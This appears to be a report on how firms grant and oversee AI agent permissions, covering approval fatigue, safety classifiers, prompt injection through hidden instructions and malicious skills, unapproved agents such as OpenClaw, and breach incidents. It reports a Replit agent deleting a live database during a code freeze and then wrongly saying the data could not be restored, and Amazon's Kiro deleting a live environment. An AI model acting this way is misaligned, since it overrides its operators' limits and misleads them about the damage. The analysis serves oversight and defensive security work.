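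If firms treat agents the same way, their paperwork will be in order. The finance manager could assess the risk before every increase in the payment limit, but compare each new limit with the previous one instead of the original. Threatening to punish rule-breakers would do little, because nobody involved would think they were breaking a rule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison had long worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until an attack caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

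The comparison with NASA is weakest for the employee who answers permission prompts. NASA's engineers examined damaged boosters and defended their conclusions in adversarial reviews. An employee who clicks "always allow" usually analyses nothing, and a careless approval rarely leaves any damage to examine. Habit is enough to explain that click. Vaughan's account is a much better fit for the manager who raises the payment limit.

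### How often people approve

Most of the usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, it asked users by default before running commands or changing files. The following figures are from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What Anthropic measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
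| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts bypassed | 25% |

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with an automated check, and did not say how many users they covered. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93 per cent.

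A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 99 commands in a hundred are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them. In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own files. But low stakes don't explain why refusals fell during a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. This decline in attention is usually called approval fatigue.

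Permission creep is clearest in the rules that users write. Only 5 per cent of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, but another 43 per cent had allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so these rules grant nearly the same access. A user who only wants to stop the prompts about one script can give the agent almost complete control of the machine. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

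Evidence from outside Anthropic is more limited but consistent with this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study in which 13 of 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that gave too little information to judge contributed to 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it doesn't show the user what the script contains.

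Software that learns from past approvals could widen permissions further. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and how much time they had. The researchers therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. For example, an employee might approve ten payments on a busy Friday only because they are short of time.

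### Supervising by interruption

Experienced users may supervise an agent better by letting it run and interrupting it than by approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

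Anthropic concluded that experienced users had not necessarily given up oversight, since they let the agent work but step in when something goes wrong. Interviews with 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) partly support this, because the developers also acted in advance to prevent mistakes. If Anthropic is right, requiring users to approve every action would take time and might add little safety.

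The interruption figures are also consistent with weaker oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead, because turns can contain different numbers of actions. If a beginner's turn contains 5 actions and an expert's contains 20, interruptions fall from one per 100 actions to fewer than one per 200. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

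Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* has comparable records from companies that use Claude Code. Jellyfish called supervision "low" when a person was active for at most 30 per cent of a turn. Supervision was low in 83 per cent of the longest 0.1 per cent of turns and in 9 per cent of turns below the 90th percentile for length. However, a turn in this data ends when a person steps in, so long turns contain little human activity almost by definition. Jellyfish also couldn't tell whether a person was stopping the agent or giving it more information.

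Researchers can't separate skill from inattention without knowing which turns were dangerous. Suppose two employees each supervise 1,000 turns, 10 of which would do harm, and each interrupts 90. Their interruption rates are the same, but one stops 8 of the harmful turns while the other, who interrupts at random, stops about one. A firm could measure this difference by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in real work and recording whether people with different amounts of experience stop them in time. It would have to compare people on similar tasks, ideally with their default settings assigned at random.

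Asking employees whether they feel in control would not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The measurements would also need repeating, because supervising agents may make people worse at it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues from decades of research on automation.

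Even a skilled supervisor can't interrupt an action that finishes before they notice it. Programmers can usually test an agent's code and discard it before release, which Anthropic gives as one reason its findings may not carry over to other fields. A payment, by contrast, can leave the account in a single tool call, before anyone has read what the agent is doing. Interruption is therefore a poor substitute for prior approval of high-impact permissions.

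### Permissions that expire

Permissions pile up partly because staff grant them to solve immediate problems, but no visible problem prompts anyone to remove them. With an expiry date, a permission ends unless somebody acts to keep it. Suppose staff grant an agent one extra permission a month. If none expires, the agent has 24 after two years. If each lasts three months and nobody renews it, the agent never has more than 3. If staff renew half of those that come due, it has about 6 after two years, and if they renew nine in ten, about 17. Expiry works only if staff consider whether a permission is still needed before renewing it, so a one-click reminder would achieve little.

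The six agencies recommend much shorter time limits for the most dangerous permissions. They want just-in-time credentials, which the system issues when an agent needs them and revokes as soon as the task is finished. The accounts assistant might receive a credential that works for ten minutes and covers one payment of a stated amount to a stated supplier. If a hidden instruction reaches the assistant an hour later, the assistant no longer has permission to make a payment. An instruction that arrives within the ten minutes can't change the payee or the amount, provided the payments system enforces both.

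### Checking each action

Some software checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, and keeps relying on that check after circumstances change. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component inside a customer support agent. Because the agent relies on stored authorisations, the attacker can use its account-management functions, then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation again at every request. This stops an agent from using a withdrawn permission, but a hidden instruction can still misuse a valid one, so the system also needs to check whether the action is what the user wanted.

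A person can make that judgement, but less well when tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

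Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to judge each risky action. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them do not reach it directly. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. While it is on, auto mode also suspends the broad interpreter rules that users have written, which reverses some of the widening of permissions.

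It did less well in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, missing 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Rasmussen's model suggests that people may also respond to a better safeguard by taking more risk. Anthropic already promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for longer, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

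People will review better if they have less to review. One way to reduce the load is to run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can act freely because it can reach little of value. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. Another way is to ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude classified 0.8 per cent of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need approval for four.

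The accounts assistant would benefit less, because payments are its main job. If one person approves all sixty payments in one sitting, the last ten come after the point where Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in twenty. If the payments system refuses unregistered accounts, the firm can have that person focus mostly on new payees and changed bank details, where the false invoice would show up.

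## How employees bring in agents without approval

A firm can review an agent's permissions only if it knows that the agent exists. Suppose the firm's accounts assistant still needs a person to approve each payment, and a clerk with a month-end deadline gets tired of waiting for approvals. She installs an agent on her work laptop and signs it in to her email and to the payments website. The firm has withheld the payment permission from its own assistant, but the clerk may make payments herself, so her agent can make them too. The agent's payment orders come from her account and look the same as hers.

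### What an agent can do that a chatbot can't

Unapproved use of AI began with chatbots. If a clerk pastes a contract into a public chatbot, the firm loses control of that text, and she may act on a wrong answer. Canale and Soulis recall that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code this way. But a plain chatbot receives only what she pastes, and its answer changes nothing in the firm's systems unless she acts on it.

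An agent can open files and emails that the clerk using it has never looked at, and act on them. It inherits all her privileges, including many that the task doesn't need, because nobody has limited them. If a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction, the agent might send a payment, whereas a chatbot might give her a false summary.

The line between chatbots and agents has blurred, since many chatbots can now connect to a user's email and files. Whatever its maker calls it, a chatbot that can send email as well as draft it counts as an agent here.

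### Five routes into a firm

The simplest way to bring in an agent is to install it on a work computer. The free agent OpenClaw can be installed with a single typed command. According to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*, users often give it wide access to their files and to the terminal, where it can run any command they could. Some give it root access, which is full control of the machine. Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, adds that OpenClaw keeps passwords and access tokens in ordinary text files, which any program running under the same account can read.

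An IT department can find a well-known agent in its inventory of installed software if the firm owns the computer. An agent on an employee's own computer won't appear there, but it may still reach the firm's systems. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* notes that personal devices often store settings for the company's private network and browser tokens that give access to work email.

An employee can use an OAuth grant to give an outside agent access to her email without installing anything. She signs up for the service and clicks "Allow" when Google or Microsoft asks whether it may read and send her mail. The service then stores a token that lets it do so. The agent gets only the access listed on the consent screen, which may be much narrower than her own, but it can use that access while her laptop is switched off, often until somebody revokes it. Security software on the laptop won't detect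 the agent, because it runs on someone else's server. The company's email administrators can see the grant if they check the list of connected applications. Nudge Security's *OpenClaw AI* (2026) describes employees who grant highly privileged access to company applications as the real risk from such tools. Nudge sells a product that addresses this problem.

Employees can combine these two routes. Balilti describes a scenario in which an employee runs an agent on a laptop at home, connects it to the company's Slack workspace and asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches Slack, reads confidential documents and replies over WhatsApp, which the company doesn't monitor. The company's Slack administrators could still find the connection, but the company would have no record of what the agent sent over WhatsApp.

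An employee can add a browser extension in a few clicks. If the extension contains an agent, the agent can read pages and press buttons on sites where the employee is already signed in, so it doesn't need a password. A payroll website, for example, receives the agent's clicks from the employee's own browser and session. A firm can list the extensions on its computers, and its web filter may record traffic to the extension's maker, but neither record shows which buttons the agent pressed. Canale and Soulis built a detector for unapproved agents on Windows computers and had it ignore connections from browsers, because visits to chatbots would otherwise have flooded the results.

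An MCP server is easier to overlook, because an employee can attach one to an agent that the firm has already approved. A developer adds a few lines to a configuration file, and the approved coding agent can then query the customer database, for example. According to the protocol's documentation, a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. The software inventory still lists the same approved agent, so somebody has to read the configuration files to notice the change. Canale and Soulis's detector reads the files in a user's profile but misses those that developers keep inside individual projects. A server can also carry an attack, since the agent reads the server's description of each tool. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports 392 confirmed cases of prompt injection in such descriptions.

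The hardest agent to find may be one that the employee wrote. A few dozen lines of Python can send a request to a model, run the commands it returns, and repeat, with the permissions of whoever started the script. Canale and Soulis looked for six kinds of trace on a computer, including installation records, settings and network connections. Claude Code left all six, while a home-made agent left only a connection to the model provider and a command window. An inventory of installed software would list the home-made agent only as Python. If the script uses a model that runs on the laptop, there is no connection to a provider to detect.

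Vendors sometimes introduce AI without any employee bringing it in. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at Australian infrastructure operators for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. Several said that vendors had switched on AI features in software the organisation already used. Staff began experimenting with the features before anybody had assessed them. It was unclear whether staff had broken a rule, because they were using an approved product and data they had permission to see.

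### Tools that agents leave behind

An agent can add to a firm's unapproved software. If the clerk asks her agent for a weekly report, it may write a script, schedule it to run every Monday and install whatever the script needs. The script can keep running after she has forgotten about it.

Canale and Soulis model how unapproved tools accumulate in a firm. The firm starts each month with X of these tools, and A employees each use an unapproved agent to create ρ more. During the month, the firm removes or employees abandon a share δ of the X tools. Some of the tools are agents that create further tools, which adds rX tools. Next month's total is then (1 − δ + r)X + ρA. The total settles at ρA/(δ − r) if δ is larger than r, and grows without limit if r is larger.

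In their illustration, each user creates half a tool a month and r is 10 per cent. If 15 per cent of the tools disappear each month, the total settles at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per user. If only 5 per cent disappear, the total grows by at least 5 per cent a month, so it at least doubles every fifteen months.

Canale and Soulis chose these values to show how the model behaves. They know of no measurement of r, which may be close to zero today, and a real firm would run out of useful things to automate long before the total became infinite. But even if r were zero, easy creation and slow removal would be enough to fill a firm with unlisted software. A firm that lost 5 per cent of its tools a month would end up with 0.5/0.05 = 10 per user.

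### OpenClaw in early 2026

OpenClaw made unapproved agents a concern for companies well outside the security industry. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot. It was renamed Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic complained about its trademark, and became OpenClaw three days later. Users send it requests through an app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it carries them out on the computer where it runs, using a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. They can extend it with skills, packages of instructions and code that anyone with an account can publish in the ClawHub registry.

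By 13 February, according to Nudge Security, more than 163,000 GitHub users had starred the project, and by 2 March the count was 247,000. Stars are bookmarks, so these counts measure interest, not installations. Ben Seri of Zafran Security explained the appeal to Fortune (2026): "The only rule is that it has no rules." ClawHub, the project's skill registry, also had few rules. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (2026) reports that an initial scan of it found almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20 per cent of the total. A malicious skill inherits whatever access the user has given the agent.

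Financial News (2026) reported that companies responded within weeks. By 8 February, the South Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao, and the smaller second-hand marketplace Danggeun, had told their employees not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices, and the company said it wanted to protect its information assets. According to Financial News, Korean companies had not formally banned a specific AI tool since they banned the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier. Asia Business Daily also found people who praised the tool's usefulness and wanted to build and test with it as much as possible.

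Meta banned OpenClaw as well. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the bans at Meta and other large technology companies to fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour. It also lists flaws in the software, including one that let outsiders bypass its login. In March, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw's use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

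Security firms had to examine the tool without endangering their own systems. Sophos advised running it only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data, and doubted that even experienced organisations could configure it safely. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* describes a test on a cloud server in which the company also connected its Google Workspace and Office 365 organisations to the agent. A separate server protects the files on employees' laptops but not a mailbox that the agent can open from anywhere, so an isolated test needs test accounts as well as a separate machine.

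Companies that banned OpenClaw still support agents in other ways. Meta's employees have an internal tool called My Claw that can search their chat logs and work files and contact colleagues on their behalf, according to eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta*. Digital Today reported that Kakao connected PlayMCP, its platform for MCP servers, to OpenClaw, which lets OpenClaw users reach Kakao's calendar, maps and music service. A company can reasonably keep a tool off its own network while serving customers who use it, but its employees may find the distinction less obvious.

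By late March, Nvidia, Anthropic, Perplexity and Snowflake had all announced products similar or complementary to OpenClaw, several of them marketed as safer, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". An employee could read that in the same month that their IT department banned the software. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, released on 30 August, is easier and faster to set up, but users still have to turn on its sandbox themselves.

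### How common unapproved agents are

The largest figures for unapproved use come from surveys, but most of these surveys are about chatbots. The best known is a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which Canale and Soulis cite alongside a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports a newer figure, apparently from the office technology company Ricoh. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports another, apparently from PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures.

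Security firms look for software on their customers' computers or for connections to their customers' accounts, so they can count agents without asking anybody. These firms include Snyk, Bitdefender, Token Security (Balilti's employer) and Noma Security. *ClawdBot's Rapid Rise*, by nhi-mgmt-group, summarised Noma's figure for OpenClaw.

| Source | Finding | Does it concern agents that can act? |
|---|---|---|
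| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools | Mostly chatbots |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 44% of employees had used AI against their employer's policy; 61% had avoided revealing that they used it | Mostly chatbots |
| Hale | Half of workers use unapproved tools every month | Not separated |
| Udinmwen | Two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools | ChatGPT and similar tools |
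| Snyk | 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server; 43% ran two or more AI coding tools | Yes, but approved and unapproved together |
| Balilti | 22% of Token Security's customers had employees using OpenClaw | Yes |
| nhi-mgmt-group | 53% of enterprises had given OpenClaw unauthorised access | Yes |
| Bitdefender | Employees had put hundreds of agents on corporate machines | Yes |

The surveys don't all measure the same behaviour. An employee can break a policy with an approved tool, for example by giving it a customer's medical records, and can use an unapproved tool without breaking any policy if the employer has none. People may also hide permitted use because they don't want colleagues to think a machine did their work, so the 61 per cent in the Melbourne–KPMG study is a poor measure of unapproved tool use. The same study found that 70 per cent used free public tools, which some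 employers allow, and 42 per cent used tools from their employer, so at least 12 per cent used both.

Self-reports can understate or overstate unapproved use. Some people won't admit to breaking a rule even in an anonymous survey, and others may not know which tools their employer has approved. A respondent who mentions ChatGPT could mean a chatbot that rewords emails or one connected to the whole mailbox. The second is far more dangerous, but researchers can't tell which one the respondent means without a separate question.

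The counts of OpenClaw do cover agents that can act, but the percentages are shares of companies, so they are a poor guide to how many employees use it. In a firm of 1,000 people, if each had a 1 in 4,000 chance of using OpenClaw, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (3,999/4,000)^1000, or about 22 per cent. Token Security's finding is therefore compatible with very few users. It also came from less than a week of analysis, apparently in late January, when the tool had just been renamed Moltbot. Noma's higher figure measures granted access rather than active use, and the two firms have different customers. Bitdefender's "hundreds" can't be turned into a rate without the number of machines it checked.

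Snyk's sample is much larger, at nearly 9,700 developer environments (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SiliconANGLE noted that Snyk published the results to support a product launch. The sample includes early adopters of Snyk's security product, who may use more AI than most developers. Snyk counted MCP servers whether or not employers had approved them, so at most 50.8 per cent of the sample had an unapproved one. Stein's classification of tools suggests that some of the servers counted only search or read.

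In August, Snyk (2026) reported from more than 3,000 enterprise accounts that most security teams see only about a third of their organisation's "AI footprint". The footprint includes datasets, databases and models, and a team may have left an approved database off its list, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of agents are unapproved.

Securonix collected counts of OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet. Bitsight found more than 30,000 in thirteen days, and SecurityScorecard found them at 42,900 internet addresses in 82 countries. These counts include hobbyists' home machines and leave out office laptops behind firewalls, so the number on corporate devices could be far higher or far lower.

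Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues provide the main evidence that unapproved agents may still be rare in some places. Between December 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators of water, energy and communications networks. Interviewees at all but one organisation reported unapproved AI use, and one interviewee estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of staff did it. They described staff using AI for drafting, research and some coding, but nobody reported an unapproved agent. These organisations are heavily regulated, so the findings might well differ in less regulated industries such as advertising.

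The interviewees were also senior people, who may be among the last to hear about a new tool. One said that staff had built their own systems for searching documents with a model, and that management found out only when the staff wanted to share them. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 earlier studies, which concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimate how much unapproved technology is in use.

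Unapproved chatbots were therefore common in early 2026, even in cautious industries. Unapproved agents probably turned up regularly among programmers and occasionally elsewhere. Their numbers have probably grown since, because installing one now takes less skill. None of these sources gives the share of employees who run an unapproved agent with access to something important, which is the figure a security manager most needs.

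### Why employees do it

The employees in these accounts are rarely malicious, and most are trying to finish their work. The Australian managers gave explanations similar to those the NCSC collected, saying that approved tools were missing, arrived late or couldn't do the job. One said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles was "not nimble enough" to take advantage of new technology. Another blamed the cost of an approved product, when public ones are often free. Some internal databases dated from the 1980s, and employees who needed to combine old records found outside tools more capable. Deadlines added pressure, since a chatbot could save hours on a report for the next meeting.

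Other employees don't know the rule, or started before it existed. One manager said that people were already using ChatGPT when the organisation wrote its policies, and they kept using it. Several organisations had no training that covered unapproved AI. Canale and Soulis describe the typical user of an unapproved agent as somebody who often doesn't know there is a policy and doesn't try to hide the agent. Their detector relies on this assumption. The assumption doesn't fit well with the 61 per cent in the Melbourne–KPMG study who avoided revealing their AI use, because people who hide a tool usually suspect that somebody would object.

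The evidence for these motives comes mostly from studies of chatbots, and the motives may be stronger for agents. A chatbot saves the clerk time writing an email to a supplier. An agent could also send the email, record the reply and pay the invoice, which her approved assistant may not do. Bitdefender notes that OpenClaw users tend to grant broad access just to get past technical obstacles. Programmers also have a reason to build their own agents, because no product does exactly what they want.

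Senior people sometimes knowingly accept the risk. A survey reported in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) found top executives nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. The ratio doesn't indicate how common this preference is in either group, and preferring speed doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. But the Australian interviews suggest that such attitudes spread, because employees took their leaders' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment. Some organisations tolerated unapproved tools until they could offer their own, and one interviewee admitted using one to prepare a technical report.

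Several Australian managers also described IT administrators who used AI informally, and one said that administrators "can install anything". None of them reported an administrator running an unapproved agent. Such an agent would inherit the administrator's rights to create accounts, change other people's access and switch off security software, so it could pose a greater risk to a firm than fifty agents on clerks' laptops.

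## What unapproved and approved tools have cost

On 19 April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, disclosed that an attacker had got into its internal systems. The attacker used an OAuth grant that a Vercel employee had given to an AI tool. Both Vercel and the tool's maker, Context.ai, published accounts, so outsiders can follow most of the attack.

### How a stolen token opened Vercel

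In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a service whose agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets and, with users' permission, acted in their other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The service then held a token with broad access to that account.

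The security company Trend Micro traces the attack to about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer, a program that steals login details, infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud servers, hired investigators, told one customer and closed the service. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then decrypted and read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that a program loads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys to other services. Marking one as sensitive prevents anyone from reading its value later. Vercel told the affected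 customers, whom it called a "limited subset", to replace their keys. It later found a few more compromised accounts and closed the incident on 16 October without publishing a cost.

Vercel could have stopped this at the first step. Context.ai notes that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. If Vercel had required an administrator's approval and the administrator had refused, there would have been no token to steal. A narrower grant would also have helped, though it's unclear how much, because neither company explains how the attacker got from a token to control of the whole account. The attacker may have used access to the mailbox, which a presentation tool has little need for, to get password-reset links.

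Neither company says whether Vercel had forbidden the tool. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its employees may have been free to try the service. The breach is therefore poor evidence that people evade bans. It does show that a written ban is weak on its own, since it would have left the "Allow All" button working.

Official approval might have prevented the breach indirectly. Context.ai sells businesses a separate product that runs on their own systems, and says the attack did not affect it. If Vercel had bought from Context.ai, it would probably have used that product. But if Vercel had approved AI Office Suite with the same permissions, the thief would have had the same token.

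### Customer records at Community Bank

On 5 May 2026 Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, discovered that somebody had used an unauthorised AI application to handle customer information. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which the bank's parent company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 11 May, lists names, social security numbers and dates of birth among the disclosed data. Because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, the company had judged the incident "material" on 7 May, meaning important enough that investors should know. The bank's services had kept running, and the company expected no material effect on its finances.

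The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this the first such filing to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The firm says the user was "presumably" an employee. The filing doesn't identify the user or the application, or give the number of customers affected.

So far the bank's accounts show little damage. CB Financial Services (2026) reported net income of $4.3 million for the quarter that ended eight weeks after the discovery, up from $3.9 million the quarter before, and did not list a cost for the incident. Deposits grew by $69.5 million, but most of that came from a new programme for treasury clients, so the total doesn't show whether ordinary customers left.

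Larger costs could come later. Several plaintiffs' law firms have announced investigations, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that some states let each victim claim a fixed sum without proving harm. If 10,000 customers each received $100 (both numbers are invented), the bank would owe $1 million, nearly 25% of its profit for the quarter. Customers also risk identity theft, which may never appear in the bank's accounts.

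The application may have been an ordinary chatbot. If so, the bank had no agent permissions to withhold, and the security agencies' advice on agents would not have helped. An approved tool that could do the same job under a contract protecting the data might have helped.

Neither loss came from prompt injection, so a complete fix for it would not have prevented either one. Arcade, a company that works on agent security, rules out prompt injection and a language model bug at Vercel. It blames a long-standing pattern in which an outside OAuth application stores many users' powerful tokens in one place. The bank's filing describes mishandled data and mentions no attacker. Snyk's count of hostile tool descriptions shows that attackers do aim prompt injection at the kinds of tools employees install, but it doesn't measure how often those attacks work or what they cost.

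### Approved agents that deleted things

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's programming agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

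The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, as Jack Vanlightly recounts. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. The freeze evidently depended on the agent obeying it, since no access control blocked the deletion. Lemkin had chosen the tool himself, so nobody had evaded an approval process.

Amazon had a similar problem with its own coding agent, Kiro. In mid-December 2025, engineers at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. A service that customers use to track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees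 for an AI coding agent’s mistake* explains that the agent had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it says can cause trouble with any developer tool, and has since required peer review for access to live systems. It also says the outage affected only one service, in one of its 39 regions according to the statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon says the second outage never happened.

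Whichever account of the outage is right, withholding permission to delete a live environment would have prevented it. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Kiro made a bad choice and had the access to carry it out, whereas Amazon says the access was the whole problem.

A later dispute at Amazon is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents for a March meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The term "AI-assisted" may also cover changes that a person wrote with AI's help and released themselves, so these incidents provide little evidence about agents that act alone.

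### Approval or permission

| Incident | Did the organisation approve the tool? | Access that made the loss possible | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, 2026 | It had not bought the tool; whether it forbade it is unknown | "Allow All" on a work account | Some customers' keys and settings |
| Community Bank, 2026 | No | Customer records that the user could pass to outside software | Names, social security numbers, dates of birth |
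| SaaStr, 2025 | Yes, the founder chose it | Deleting a live database | Data on over 1,200 executives, since recovered |
| Amazon, 2025 | Yes, Amazon makes it | An operator's permissions, wider than intended | 13 hours' loss of one service in one region |

Narrower permissions would have changed the outcome at Vercel, SaaStr and Amazon more reliably than approving or banning the tools. Approving AI Office Suite would not have made an "Allow All" token safer. Banning Kiro would have prevented the deletion at Amazon, but an engineer with the same excessive permissions could still have made a similar mistake by hand.

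The bank is the exception, because the harm was in sending records to software it had not vetted. Approval can also give an organisation more control over a tool. After its outage, Amazon could add a review step for Kiro. Vercel could have blocked AI Office Suite or limited its access to Google Workspace, but it could not control how Context.ai stored the token.

These four incidents are better evidence of how losses happen than of whether approved or unapproved tools cause more of them. Four is too few to estimate a rate, and the incidents became public for different reasons. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose material breaches, Vercel had to warn customers whose keys were at risk, and Amazon's outage became widely known because employees talked to a newspaper. When an approved agent deletes something, many firms probably repair the damage and never mention it, and firms may not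 even notice leaks through unapproved tools.

### IBM's $670,000

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* estimates the cost of shadow AI, the use of AI tools without an employer's approval. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and published the study. One in five organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11 per cent were unsure whether they had had one. Because every organisation studied had suffered a breach, the study can't show whether unapproved tools make a breach more likely.

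Organisations whose staff used a lot of unapproved AI, or "shadow AI", had breaches costing $4.74 million on average, $670,000 more than those with little or none. These averages include breaches whether or not shadow AI played a part in them. Breaches that did involve shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, only $190,000 above the overall average of $4.44 million.

Going by these averages, something other than shadow AI incidents seems to explain much of the $670,000. If every organisation belonged to either the high-use or the low-use group, about 55 per cent were in the high-use group (0.55 × 4.74 + 0.45 × 4.07 ≈ 4.44). If all the reported shadow AI incidents, 20 per cent of the sample, were also in that group, breaches in the rest of it (35 per cent of the sample) would have cost about $4.80 million on average, more than the breaches that involved shadow AI.

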